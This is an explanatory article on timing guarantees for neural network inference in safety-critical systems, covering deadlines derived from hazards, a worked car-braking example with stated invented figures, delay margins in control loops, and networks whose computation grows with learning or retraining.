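# Response-time limits for neural networks: how a network becomes too slow, and how to show that it will not

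## What it means for a neural network to answer too late

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as a list of the objects in view, through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the numbers it multiplies by, called weights. Each run of the trained network on a new input is called an inference. An inference takes from a few milliseconds to more than a second, depending on the network and the hardware.

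In a car, an aircraft or a medical device, the surroundings keep changing while the network computes, so a correct output can arrive too late to be used. The delay hardly matters for a program that sorts holiday photographs. Real-time computing, a branch of computer science, treats the time of a result as part of its correctness. Despite its name, a real-time system need not be fast. If the limit is two seconds, a controller that always responds within two seconds is sound, while one that is usually much quicker but occasionally takes three is not. In *Timing guarantees for inference of AI models in embedded systems*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2025) call predictable execution of network inference "a major challenge" and count limited memory and the scheduling of several networks at once among the obstacles.

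In an invented example, a car's forward camera feeds a detection network whose output triggers emergency braking. The numbers given for the car are also invented.

### Response time, deadline and overrun

Response time is the delay from the arrival of an input to the delivery of the output, including any waiting. *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (Blanco, Russo and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as the finish time minus the arrival time. Execution time is only the time the computation takes when nothing interrupts it. If an image waits 15 milliseconds (ms) for the processor to come free and the network then takes 40 ms to process it, the execution time is 40 ms and the response time is 55 ms.

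The deadline is the longest response time allowed for one inference. If an input arrives at time *a* and its output is ready at time *f*, a deadline of *D* requires that *f* − *a* ≤ *D*. The hazard that the system guards against determines *D*. An inference that finishes after its deadline is an overrun. With a deadline of 50 ms, the inference above is an overrun even though the computation took only 40 ms. A bound on the worst-case execution time (WCET), the longest execution time possible on given hardware, is therefore not enough to show that an inference will meet its deadline.

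A time-out failure occurs when no usable output arrives by the deadline, however good a late output may be. The network may overrun the deadline, or it may hang and never finish. Programmers also use "timeout" for the timer that detects lateness, but the failure can happen without a timer, in which case nobody notices it. A timer can also be set to the wrong limit. If the deadline is 50 ms, a timer set to 80 ms gives no alarm when an output arrives at 70 ms, while a timer set to 30 ms raises alarms about outputs that would have arrived on time.

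*Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) uses the word in a third way. It counts a timeout whenever an inference exceeds its allotted time, which is set from the highest rate that the network sustained without competition. This is a sensible measure for comparing ways of sharing a chip, which was the paper's purpose. But the allotted time is not based on any hazard, so a timeout in this sense may or may not endanger anybody.

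Tail latency is the response time of the slowest small share of inferences, such as the slowest 1 in 1,000. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark for in-car hardware, uses the 99.9th percentile for driving tasks, meaning the time within which 999 of 1,000 inferences finish. It uses the 90th percentile for an in-car language assistant, because that task is not safety-critical. The single-stream test in *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) also used the 90th. Higher percentiles need longer test runs, and with the 99.9th a company can finish testing in about a day rather than weeks. At 15 frames per second, a rate the benchmark gives as an example, one frame in 1,000 is one every 67 seconds, so a network with a good 99.9th percentile can still be very late on about one frame per minute of driving.

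### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

How serious an overrun is depends on what the network's output is used for. A deadline is hard if a single miss counts as a failure of the system; *The Importance, Design and Implementation of a Middleware for Networked Control Systems* (2009) gives aircraft flight control as its example. A deadline is firm if a late result is worthless but an occasional miss is tolerable. For example, when a camera inspects parts on a conveyor belt, a result that arrives after the part has passed the ejector is useless, but the factory can tolerate a few bad parts in a batch. A deadline is soft if a late result only loses value, as in video streaming, where the viewer sees a stutter. The same detector could therefore have a hard deadline in a braking function and a soft one in a program that counts free parking spaces.

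These classes need different evidence. Blanco and colleagues require every hard job to meet its deadline even if all its parts take their worst-case execution time. For soft jobs, they measure the share that finish in time, and they let the scheduler delay, cancel or reject soft work to protect the hard jobs. They also warn that a good overall share can hide very poor service to one client.

The word "every" needs a qualification. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) points out that, on a strict reading, no hard real-time system exists, because someone can always smash the hardware. It suggests requiring instead that the software always meet its deadlines unless the hardware fails.

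### The work inside one inference

A network consists of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and produces another. In a dense layer, the simplest kind, the processor computes each output by multiplying every input by a trained number called a weight, adding up the products, and adding one more trained number, the bias. It then applies a simple function, such as one that replaces negative results with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. In a feed-forward network, the numbers pass from the first layer to the last without looping back.

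A dense layer with four inputs and three outputs has 12 weights and 3 biases. Each output needs four multiplications, three additions to sum the products and one addition for the bias, so the layer needs 24 operations in total. *Measuring what Really Matters* (2021) gives the general formula as 2 × *N*out × *N*in, where the two *N*s are the numbers of outputs and inputs. Many processors do a multiplication and an addition in one step, called a multiply-accumulate, and engineers often count those steps instead. The same paper's formula for that count is *N*out × (*N*in + 1), which gives 15 for this layer. *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019) leaves out the biases, which gives 12. An operation count quoted without its convention can therefore be off by a factor of two.

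None of these totals depends on the values of the inputs. The processor multiplies by zero just as it does by any other number, so this layer takes the same 24 operations for a black image as for one of a crowded crossing. This holds for every layer in a network whose layer sizes are fixed. Convolutional layers, the usual kind for images, slide a small block of weights across the picture, so they need more operations for a larger picture, but the designer normally fixes the picture size too. The exceptions are software and chips that skip zeros, and input-dependent networks, whose amount of computation varies with the input.

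Gujarati, Alzayat and colleagues (2020) tested this regularity in *Serving DNNs like Clockwork*. They describe a network as a predefined sequence of operations with no conditional branches (steps of the form "if this, then do that"). They ran ResNet50v2, an image classifier, 11 million times on random inputs, alone on a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). The 99.99th percentile of running time was within 0.03% of the median. About 1,100 runs fall beyond that percentile, and it doesn't show how long they took, so the result is very strong evidence of regularity but not an upper bound.

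Execution times measured in a driving setting vary far more. Liu, Wang and Shi (2022), in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, gave the same input to eleven models and algorithms. LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings, averaged 82 ms, with 282 ms between its fastest and slowest runs, although its weights and structure did not change. This is compatible with the constant execution time that Gujarati and colleagues measured, because they timed only the network itself. Liu and colleagues timed the whole chain that a driver relies on, from reading the image to a final step that groups pixels into lanes, and the work in that final step depends on how many candidate pixels the network has marked.

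### From operations to milliseconds

Two networks with the same operation count can take different amounts of time, because the processor also has to fetch weights and inputs from memory and store the results. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the 724 million multiply-accumulates in AlexNet, an early image classifier, would need nearly 3,000 million accesses to main memory, or about four each. Small memories next to the arithmetic units let a chip reuse numbers it has already fetched, which can cut main-memory reads in AlexNet's convolutional layers by a factor of up to 500. Engineers call a network memory-bound if moving data limits its speed and compute-bound if arithmetic does.

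Response time also depends on how the hardware divides the work. A GPU contains many arithmetic units, and a small network leaves some of them idle. On NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU, Martín and colleagues got 147 inferences per second from MobileNetV2, a small network, and 52 from ConvNeXt Large, the largest in their test. MobileNetV2 does far less arithmetic, yet it ran less than three times as fast. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for use inside machines, they restricted ConvNeXt Large to half of the GPU's processing blocks, and its rate fell from 33 inferences per second to 18. The time per inference thus rose from about 30 ms to about 56 ms, though the number of operations had not increased.

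### Internal changes and outside causes

An internal change is a change in the network's structure, weights, numerical state or compiled form. Numerical state means the format and size of the numbers that the network stores and passes between layers. The compiled form, or compiled engine, is the executable that an optimising compiler produces for one device. Martín and colleagues used NVIDIA's TensorRT compiler for their Jetson board, which merges layers and picks the most efficient GPU routines for the chip.

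| Kind of change | Example | Operations | Route to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | A fourth output | 32 instead of 24 | More arithmetic, more weights to fetch |
| Weights | Retraining gives the 12 weights new values | 24 | None here; elsewhere, new values can give an input-dependent step more to do |
| Numerical state | 32-bit numbers replace 8-bit ones | 24 | Weights and biases fill 60 bytes instead of 15, so memory traffic grows |
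| Compiled form | A new engine runs the bias addition as a separate step | 24 | An extra trip to memory and back |

The effect is too small to measure in a layer of this size, but in a network with millions of weights the same changes can use up the margin before a deadline. In three of the four rows, the slowdown could not be predicted from the layer's operation count.

Outside causes delay a network's answers without changing the network itself. The most familiar is other programs running on the same chip. When Gujarati and colleagues ran inferences in concurrent threads, the GPU completed up to 25% more of them per second, but tail latency rose a hundredfold. Heat and power limits can slow the chip's clock. Martín and colleagues saw the Jetson Orin Nano's clock drop to nearly half its maximum with two networks running, and traced the drop to the board's power limit of about 20 watts. Heavier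 input traffic lengthens the queue. If a network needs 40 ms per image and images arrive every 30 ms, the response time is 40 ms for the first image, 50 ms for the second and 60 ms for the third, and it keeps growing even though the execution time stays the same.

A response time may double because the network does twice the arithmetic or because the clock runs at half speed, and the measurement alone does not show which. The cause matters because withdrawing a model update does not help if the chip is short of power. An engineer can check for an internal cause by timing the old and new versions alone on the same chip at a fixed clock speed; any difference that remains is internal to the network. Martín and colleagues checked for an external cause by moving their unchanged networks to a larger Jetson board, where power was no longer the constraint, and fixing its clock at the smaller board's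 maximum. The share of timeouts fell drastically.

### Late and wrong are separate failures

An output can be late whether or not it is correct. An accuracy score measures only correctness, because it compares outputs with known answers without timing them. Shojaei and colleagues therefore ask for two runs of each network, one for accuracy and one for tail latency. Their reference version of SSD, an object detector, sets the accuracy that competitors have to match to within 0.1%, but its 99.9th-percentile latency on high-resolution images was 592 ms on a data-centre GPU. They describe this as one to two orders of magnitude too slow for real-time driving.

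When a vehicle's neural network detects an obstacle correctly but too late, the vehicle is already too close to avoid it, even with working brakes. *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (2026) describes how delays in inference and in the network connection push the control decision "beyond the physical window for safe intervention".

*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) is an early paper that counts lateness among a network's faults (HAD stands for highly automated driving). It lists "too long computation time" as one of five example error types. The other four are reporting an object that is not there, missing one that is, misjudging an object's size or position, and giving an unreliable confidence value.

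An error, in their usage, is a measurable malfunction of the network, and a failure is a malfunction of the whole driving system, such as braking for no reason. Not every error leads to a failure. A time-out failure, as defined above, counts as an error in their terms because the network does not deliver its output in time. Whether the car then fails depends on the situation and on the car's other systems, such as a fallback, which is a simpler function that takes over when the network's output is late or missing.

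Sämann and colleagues list the entry but do little with it, and their account of where errors come from fits it rather badly. They trace an error to particular input data that expose a weakness in the network, but a fixed network does the same work on every input and may be late only because the chip is busy. They count "lack of efficiency", which includes inference time, among a network's five basic weaknesses. But the two kinds of monitoring they propose for a network in service detect uncertain predictions and unfamiliar inputs, not late answers. They also give no number for "too long", which can't be derived from the network's properties because it depends on how soon the car has to brake.

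## Deriving the time limit from the hazard

To derive a deadline for the network, engineers first name the hazard, meaning the potential source of harm. They then work out how long the system can go without a correct action before the harm becomes unavoidable. They subtract every delay outside the network, such as the time the camera takes to deliver an image. The remaining time is the network's deadline.

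A deadline is a performance requirement, so it should be derived from the hazard before anybody chooses a network. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists eight basic steps of a functional safety assessment, in which hazard analysis is the first, the specification of safety requirements is the fourth, and design comes later. A limit set by timing the network and adding a margin would instead depend on the network, and would rise if somebody installed a slower one. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* (Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar habit in industry, where engineers add a margin such as a "50% buffer" on processor use without a formal understanding of where the system stops being safe.

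### A late command as a source of harm

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that covers design errors and bad interactions between components as well as broken parts. The analysts list the accidents and hazards, then draw a diagram of every controller, the commands it sends and the feedback it receives. They check four ways each command could be unsafe: it is given in the wrong situation, it is missing when needed, it lasts too long or too short a time, or it comes too early or too late. For every unsafe command, they describe how it could arise and write a requirement to prevent it.

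Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, applied the method to a planned flight test in which a neural network steers an aircraft into formation behind a piloted one. The network sends its commands to a safety filter, which changes them only as much as needed to keep the aircraft from colliding or leaving the permitted airspace. A selector then passes on either the filtered command or the command of a safety pilot on board. The analysis has an entry for lateness at each of these points.

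| Late command | Possible result | Cause given | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network to filter | Unstable flight or a failed test | Network out of step with filter and airframe | Common clock |
| Filter to selector | Aircraft too close together, or outside the permitted airspace | Filter out of step, or its computation overruns the time frame | Common clock; solution within a portion of the frame |
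| Selector to airframe | Loss of control | Selector out of step | Common clock |
| Pilot to selector | Any of these | Distraction or loss of sight | Pilot ends the test |

Long computation appears as a cause of lateness for the filter but not for the network. This is a gap, because a common clock does not help a network that needs more time than the frame allows. Hobbs and colleagues come closer to the problem in their entry on data recording, where they ask whether the network has time on the flight hardware to finish its work and send its data to the recorder. They describe the requirements as early-stage and leave the filter's operating frequency and tolerance of delay to the design process. STPA gives the engineer a list of the commands that need a deadline and the harm that each deadline prevents, but the number of milliseconds has to come from the physics.

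For the invented car, the unsafe command is roughly that the network reports an obstacle in the car's path too late for the brakes to stop the car before it hits the obstacle.

### How long the system can wait

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines the *fault-tolerant time interval* as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The system must both detect the fault and react to it within this interval.

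The counterpart outside the car industry is the *process safety time*, which is defined in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and in IEC 61511, its version for chemical plants and the rest of the process industry. In both standards it is measured from a failure that could lead to a hazardous event. IEC 61511 measures up to the event itself, while IEC 61508 measures up to the moment by which the protective action must be complete. Suppose a vessel bursts 60 seconds after its cooling fails, and a relief valve can prevent this only if it is fully open within 45 seconds. The process safety time is then 60 seconds under IEC 61511 and 45 seconds under IEC 61508. Anyone who receives such a figure from another team should ask which definition the team used.

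These intervals are properties of the whole vehicle or plant and cover the full chain from sensor to actuator, so none of them is the deadline for one inference. They also begin with a fault, whereas the ordinary work of a braking network begins when an obstacle comes into view. The car therefore has to pass two checks. It must react to an obstacle in time when everything is working, and it must detect a late or missing network output and switch to a fallback in time.

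### What the AI-safety standards add

The older standards offer little help with neural networks. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is an identical national edition of that report. Fink, Adiego and colleagues write in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that IEC 61511 does not consider neural networks for safety instrumented systems, which bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong.

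TR 5469's clause on levels of automation lists the "responsiveness of the AI system" among the aspects that bear on functional safety, but gives no number for it. The report's division of an AI system into layers is more useful for setting a deadline. It expects a deep-learning model to fall into a class that existing standards cover only in part, or into one for which adequate methods don't yet exist. Software libraries and machine code can be assessed under existing standards. Execution time depends heavily on that code and the chip it runs on, so established timing methods should carry over to a neural network more easily than established ways of showing that its answers are right.

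In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles (*Road vehicles*, 2024). Fink and colleagues list it with TR 5469 and ISO/IEC 24029 among the few standards that address machine learning in safety-critical uses, and they draw a common workflow from the three. A safety engineer sets a high-level requirement from a risk analysis, a control engineer turns it into a concrete specification, and a specialist in formal methods writes that specification as a property a tool can check. This general workflow suits time limits well. For the invented car, the safety engineer would require that the car not hit a stationary obstacle it can see from 37 m. The control engineer would specify full braking within a certain time, and the formal property would be *f* − *a* ≤ *D* for every image. The value of *D* depends on the car, so a general standard cannot supply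 it.

The catalogue entry for TR 5469, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), still listed it as current in August 2026. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to have three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry, describes Part 1 as requirements for use with existing functional safety standards, and still listed it as planned in May 2026. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will contain examples. Comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. Unless the new specification has since appeared, an engineer in late 2026 still has to take the time interval from ISO 26262, IEC 61508 or IEC 61511.

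### The braking example

The numbers for the car are illustrative. It travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and a stationary obstacle first becomes visible to its camera at 37 m. The brakes slow the car at 7 m/s², and it should stop 0.4 m short of the obstacle. A car braking from speed *v* with deceleration *b* travels *v*²/2*b* before it stops, which here is 400/14, or about 28.6 m. Subtracting this distance and the 0.4 m margin from 37 m leaves 8 m. The car covers 8 m in 400 ms, so full braking has to begin within 400 ms of the obstacle becoming visible.

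With *d* for the sighting distance and *r* for the reserve, the time available is

*T* = (*d* − *r*)/*v* − *v*/2*b*.

The other parts of the chain take most of it.

| Delay | Duration (ms) | Time left (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera takes and delivers the image | 50 | 350 |
| Wait for the next image | 50 | 300 |
| Planning software decides to brake | 60 | 240 |
| Data bus carries the command | 20 | 220 |
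| Brakes build up force | 150 | 70 |

The wait for the next image is the easiest entry to forget. If the obstacle comes into view just after the camera has taken an image, the camera doesn't capture it until the next one, up to 50 ms later. For this reason, Wilson, Al Arafat and colleagues distinguish a task's response time from its event reaction time in *Physics-Informed Mixed-Criticality Scheduling for F1Tenth Cars with Preemptable ROS 2 Executors*. In their example, a task runs every 100 ms, computes for 50 ms and may wait up to 30 ms for other tasks. It reacts in 70 ms to an event that occurs before it reads its sensors, but it can need 170 ms if the event has to wait for the next run. A test that measures from the arrival of the image will miss this part of the delay.

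The network could take 70 ms, but its deadline is 50 ms because a new image arrives every 50 ms. If each inference took 70 ms, the queue of waiting images would keep growing. Meeting the 50 ms deadline prevents this and leaves 20 ms for a fallback. The deadline depends partly on the car's design, since two processors taking alternate images could each use the full 70 ms.

Every duration in the table has to be an upper bound, because if they were averages, the system would respond too late about half the time. Adding up upper bounds is pessimistic, since the worst cases seldom coincide. The entry for the brakes is also pessimistic, because it treats the 150 ms of build-up as time without any braking, although a force that rises evenly would add only about as much stopping distance as a 75 ms delay. But the calculation is optimistic in assuming that the network recognises the obstacle in the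 first image that shows it. If the planning software waits for a second image to confirm the detection, to avoid braking for nothing, that takes another 50 ms and leaves the network only 20 ms.

The example also shows why the end point of a safety interval matters. If the network goes silent just as the obstacle appears, the car hits it after 1.85 seconds, but braking must start within the first 0.4 seconds to prevent the collision. Someone who treats the collision as the hazardous event might wrongly tell the software team that it has the full 1.85 seconds.

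The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. At 21 m/s the time available falls from 400 to 243 ms, less than the 330 ms that the rest of the chain takes, so no network would be fast enough. At 19 m/s it rises to 569 ms. If a damp road reduces the deceleration to 6.5 m/s², the car at 20 m/s has only about 292 ms, which is again too little. A deadline of 50 ms therefore holds only for a particular speed, grip and sighting distance, and the written requirement should state all three. Slowing down is also a remedy, because it gives the network more time. The National Academies' report recommends it for a vehicle that cannot identify an object 100 m ahead, so that the vision system gets a closer look.

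Wilson and colleagues let the limit change while the car drives. In their example, a small autonomous race car has to react within 60 ms on a straight and within 40 ms on a curve. A single limit would have to be 40 ms everywhere, which leaves less processor time for other work. Their scheduler switches to a stricter mode and drops less critical tasks when the car approaches a difficult stretch. Before switching, it has to wait until no task is running or queued. Their model calculates the longest possible wait, which anyone using this approach has to include in the time budget.

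### Feedback loops

Emergency braking is a single action, but a controller that keeps an aircraft level or a car in its lane makes continuous corrections, each based on the latest measurement. A late correction responds to an error that has since changed, so it may push the vehicle further off course. The tolerable delay follows from how the control loop responds to oscillations.

Imagine a small oscillation travelling once round the loop, through the sensor, the controller and the vehicle. At one frequency, the crossover frequency *ω*c, it comes back at exactly its original size. The phase margin *φ* is the additional lag at that frequency at which the correction would feed the oscillation instead of damping it. A pure delay *τ* does not change the size of an oscillation but makes it lag by an angle of *ω*c*τ*. The loop reaches the edge of stability when this lag uses up the phase margin,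 so the longest extra delay, called the delay margin, is

*τ*max = *φ*/*ω*c,

with the angle in radians. For a phase margin of 45°, or 0.785 radians, and a crossover frequency of 10 radians per second, the delay margin is about 79 ms.

At 79 ms the oscillation no longer dies out, so the limit must be well below that. If the control engineer wants to keep 30° of the 45° phase margin in reserve, the remaining 15° allow about 26 ms. Those 26 ms have to cover the network's response time and every other delay missing from the model used to calculate the margin, including the wait for the next sample. Faster loops allow less time. The neural network in NASA's F-15 research aircraft, for instance, had to run at 40 Hz, or once every 25 ms.

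The formula also assumes a constant delay and a linear loop, in which twice the error produces twice the correction, so it gives no guarantee for a network that takes 20 ms on one image and 70 ms on the next. One way to make the delay constant is to hold every output until the start of the next period, which Xu and colleagues call Logical Execution Time. With a period of 50 ms, the delay is always 50 ms, provided that the computation finishes within the period.

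Stability is a weak requirement. A stable control loop eventually returns the vehicle to its course, but Xu and colleagues point out that the vehicle can do something dangerous first, such as swerve out of its lane. They therefore measure how far the vehicle strays from its ideal path over a limited time and compare that distance with the largest safe deviation. They base their argument about overruns on the same measure.

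### Whether every overrun is a failure

Treating a deadline as hard lets two teams work separately. The control engineers assume that every output arrives on time, the software engineers show that it does, and neither team needs the other's models. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this separation has worked well, but they consider it increasingly difficult to maintain on modern hardware.

The alternative is a weakly-hard limit, which allows at most *m* misses in any *K* consecutive runs. Xu and colleagues count hits, so their "at least 9 in 10" means at most 1 miss in 10. They also use a simpler form that limits only the number of misses in a row.

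Such a limit restricts the pattern of misses, which a percentile does not. At 20 images per second, the car's network processes 72,000 images an hour. If 1% may be late, all 720 late images could fall within 36 seconds. A limit of 1 miss in any 100 consecutive runs keeps late images at least five seconds apart. Two limits that allow the same share of misses can also differ, since 2 in any 10 permits two misses in a row and 1 in any 5 does not.

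A weakly-hard limit means little until the designers decide what happens when the network misses a deadline. They first choose which command the vehicle follows until the next one arrives. Under a "hold" policy it repeats the last command, and under a "zero" policy it sets the command to zero. For the invented car, zero would release the brakes in the middle of an emergency stop. Hold would keep them on, but if the miss came before the first brake command, the car would continue without braking.

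They also have to decide what to do with the late computation. The "kill" policy stops it and starts the next run on schedule. If the network needs 60 ms for every image and the deadline is 50 ms, it will never produce an output under this policy. The "skip-next" policy lets the late run finish and skips the next one. Although an output after 60 ms is within the 70 ms available in the braking example, the network now processes only every second image, so 100 ms may pass, instead of 50, before an obstacle appears in an image that the network processes. The whole chain then takes 440 ms, which is 40 ms too long.

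Xu and colleagues propose replacing the rule that a task must never miss its deadline with a limit on how far the vehicle may stray from its ideal path through the combined effect of late outputs, inaccurate estimates and the controller's own behaviour. They give two reasons for judging overruns by their effect on the vehicle. First, caches, pipelines and layered memory make execution times vary, and a few are very long, so a tight upper bound is hard to find and a safe one means reserving time for cases that almost never occur. Second, a late output matters little while a vehicle travels steadily but may matter a great deal during a sharp manoeuvre.

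The braking example supports their second point. Suppose the system kills late runs, so that each miss loses one image and delays the response by 50 ms. At 20 m/s there are only 20 ms to spare. A single miss on the first image that shows the obstacle then leads to a collision or at least uses up the reserve, so the deadline is hard. At 19 m/s there are 189 ms to spare, so the deadline tolerates three misses in a row but not four.

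However, this reasoning depends on an accurate model of the car, and it fails if the grip or the sighting distance is slightly worse than assumed. In Wilson and colleagues' framework, the user has to supply the physics model and validate it separately. The scheduler model also needs its own validation, and the environment has to be known in advance, as it is on a racetrack but not on a public road. Much of the mathematics in Xu and colleagues' chapter starts from linear models with a fixed period, which describe small corrections around a steady course better than an emergency stop.

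The model also has to represent how misses cluster. Suppose that 1 image in 1,000 is late and that the car can tolerate three misses in a row. If the misses were independent, a run of four would occur about once in 1,600 years of continuous driving. If the same share of images were late but always in groups of four, the car would exceed its limit 18 times an hour. Clustering is the more realistic assumption for some causes. When the Jetson board in Martín and colleagues' tests reached its power limit, the clock slowed for every inference. An input-dependent network may also need more computation at a crowded crossing, which is where the car is most likely to have to brake.

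A weakly-hard limit therefore still needs proof that the fourth consecutive miss cannot happen or is rare enough. It also makes the two teams depend on each other again, because the control engineers have to repeat their analysis whenever a new version of the network changes the pattern of misses, even if the share of late outputs stays the same.

The case for judging overruns by their effect is strongest for a feedback loop with a well-tested model and some margin for error, such as lane keeping on a motorway. It is weak for emergency braking, because the critical image can come at any moment and, at the speed the engineers used to set the limit, the stopping distance leaves no time for an overrun.

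## Internal changes that add computation

A network that meets its deadline when it enters service can miss it later if each input starts to require more computation. If the layer sizes are fixed, this happens only when somebody changes the structure. But in some networks the workload depends on what the network has learned, the confidence of its predictions, the number of objects it proposes or the amount of text it writes before acting, so new weights alone can make the network slower.

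### Networks that grow during use

NASA used a network of this kind, the Dynamic Cell Structure (DCS) network, in the flight control system of an F-15 research aircraft, which had to cope with damage such as a stuck rudder. A pre-trained network supplied the expected stability coefficients, which describe how strongly the aircraft reacts to changes in its attitude and control surfaces. When measurements in flight differed from these values, DCS networks learned the difference and supplied a correction. *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks* (Darrah, Taylor and Skias) describes five DCS networks, one for each group of coefficients, and reports that the system completed its flight tests.

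A DCS network stores what it has learned in nodes, each of which represents a typical combination of inputs, such as a speed, an altitude and two angles. For each new input, the program finds the closest node (the best match) and the second-best match, which it needs to update the connections between neighbouring nodes. According to NASA Tech Briefs (2006), the network starts with two nodes and adds others one at a time where they most reduce the overall error.

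The program finds the best match by calculating the distance from the input to every node (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002, *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*). The search time therefore grows in proportion to the number of nodes. With four inputs, one squared distance takes four subtractions, four multiplications and three additions, so two nodes need 22 operations and 500 nodes need 5,500. If the processor took 10 microseconds per node (an invented figure), searching five networks of 500 nodes each would take 25 ms per input.

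Learning adds much more computation. The DCS program collects a block of samples and goes through it several times. With 20 samples and five passes (again, invented numbers), each network performs 100 searches per block. At 500 nodes, those searches take half a second, so learning on the same processor could delay the corrections unless the corrections have priority.

The final number of nodes is hard to predict because it depends on the flight. Yerramalla, Fuller and Cukic (2010) found in *Dynamic Allocation in Neural Networks for Adaptive Controllers* that the usual rules for adding nodes were not fully robust when the input data varied. They were studying how well the network represents its data, but the result also suggests that a few test flights are a poor guide to the network's eventual size. Damage to the aircraft is likely to cause a lot of new learning, so the network may be slowest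 when the pilot most needs its corrections.

Reserving memory in advance can limit how much a network grows. Mackall and colleagues note that the DCS program makes no dynamic allocation calls, meaning that it never requests more memory while it runs. They report this as a feature of that program, not as a general ban. Avoiding these calls helps with timing because they can take an unpredictable amount of time. It also means that all the nodes must fit into the reserved memory, so the network has a maximum size that engineers can time. The drawback is that a full network can only adjust the nodes it already has.

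Mackall and colleagues require timing tests to show that the flight computer performs adequately in the worst case, or "degrades gracefully when saturated". If the network communicates over a data bus, the tests have to run with the whole system operating as in flight. They also ask testers to check how long a learning network takes to adapt, and suggest limits on learning time or learning cycles as possible acceptance criteria. For a DCS network, a worst-case test has to start with all the nodes in place, because a new network has only two.

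The 40 Hz requirement mentioned earlier applied to the pre-trained network, whose sample specification sets that rate for a Motorola 88000 processor, with less than 512 KB of program storage and 256 KB of working memory. That network's weights were frozen after training and its signals only ran forward, so it did the same work in every cycle. A test of that network does not show how long the DCS networks would take after an hour of learning.

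### Early exits

An early exit is a point inside a network where computation can stop before the final layer. At each exit, a few extra layers produce a provisional answer and a confidence value. If the confidence reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, the network returns that answer. Otherwise, computation continues through the remaining layers. Easy images therefore use fewer layers than difficult ones, which go through the whole network.

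If a share *p*ᵢ of inputs leaves at exit *i* after a time *t*ᵢ, the mean execution time is

*E*[*T*] = *p*₁*t*₁ + *p*₂*t*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*t*ₙ.

Suppose the invented car's network has exits at 14, 28 and 44 ms, and 70% of images leave at the first exit, 20% at the second and 10% at the last. The mean time is 9.8 + 5.6 + 4.4 = 19.8 ms. The engineers then retrain the network, and the shares become 40%, 30% and 30%. The mean rises by 37%, to 5.6 + 8.4 + 13.2 = 27.2 ms, although the layers and exits are the same.

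The retrained network may even be better. Neural networks are often too confident, and training that corrects this lowers the confidence values, so fewer images reach the threshold at the first exit and more need further computation. Raising the threshold has the same effect. A change in the images also has this effect, for instance when there is more driving in the dark in winter, but that cause is outside the network.

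| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 19.8 ms | 27.2 ms |
| Median | 14 ms | 28 ms |
| 90th percentile | 28 ms | 44 ms |
| Maximum | 44 ms | 44 ms |

The last exit caps the time at 44 ms, below the 50 ms deadline, so retraining causes no overruns if the network has the processor to itself. Retraining raises the 90th percentile by 16 ms, but a safety engineer who had set the limit from the maximum would not need to change anything.

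The higher mean can still harm other programs on the same processor. Suppose a second task, such as reading road signs, needs 25 ms per image and runs whenever the detector has finished. Before retraining, the two together need 44.8 ms on average and can keep up with an image every 50 ms. After retraining, they need 52.2 ms, so the second task falls steadily further behind. Difficult images tend to come in clusters, so the second task could fall behind for a while even before retraining.

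A designer can lower the cap by forcing the network to answer at the second exit when time is short. This limits the computation to 28 ms, but it cuts short the processing of the images for which the network's confidence is lowest.

### Networks that iterate to a solution

Some networks repeat one computation until the result is accurate enough, instead of using a fixed series of layers. Their execution time is roughly the number of repetitions multiplied by the time per repetition.

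In a neural differential equation, the network's internal numbers *h* change continuously according to d*h*/d*t* = *f*(*h*, *t*), where *f* is a small trained network. A numerical solver starts from the input and computes this change in many short steps, evaluating *f* at least once per step. An adaptive solver also estimates its error as it goes. Where *h* changes abruptly, it takes shorter steps and may discard a step and try again, both of which add evaluations of *f*.

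A deep equilibrium model looks for a state that its computation leaves unchanged, *z* = *f*(*z*, *x*), where *x* is the input. In the simplest version, the program puts a first guess for *z* into *f*, puts the result back in, and continues until the numbers hardly change. If every round multiplies the remaining error by a factor *q* below 1, then reducing the error from *e*₀ to *e* takes

*k* = ln(*e*₀/*e*) / ln(1/*q*)

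rounds. To reduce the error a thousandfold, a network with *q* = 0.5 needs 10 rounds, one with *q* = 0.9 needs 66, and one with *q* = 0.95 needs 135. At 0.5 ms per round, these take 5, 33 and about 68 ms. Since *q* depends on the weights, retraining can change a fast network into one that misses a 50 ms deadline, even though each round costs exactly as much as before.

Chen, Rubanova and colleagues reported this kind of growth in 2018, when they introduced neural differential equations. The solver needed more evaluations as training went on, presumably because the function it had to follow became more complex. In 2021, Bai, Koltun and Kolter described the same problem in deep equilibrium models. They added a training penalty on strong responses of *f* to small changes in *z*, which in the simple version above means keeping *q* low. The penalty makes slow convergence less likely, but it does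 not guarantee a maximum number of rounds for every possible input.

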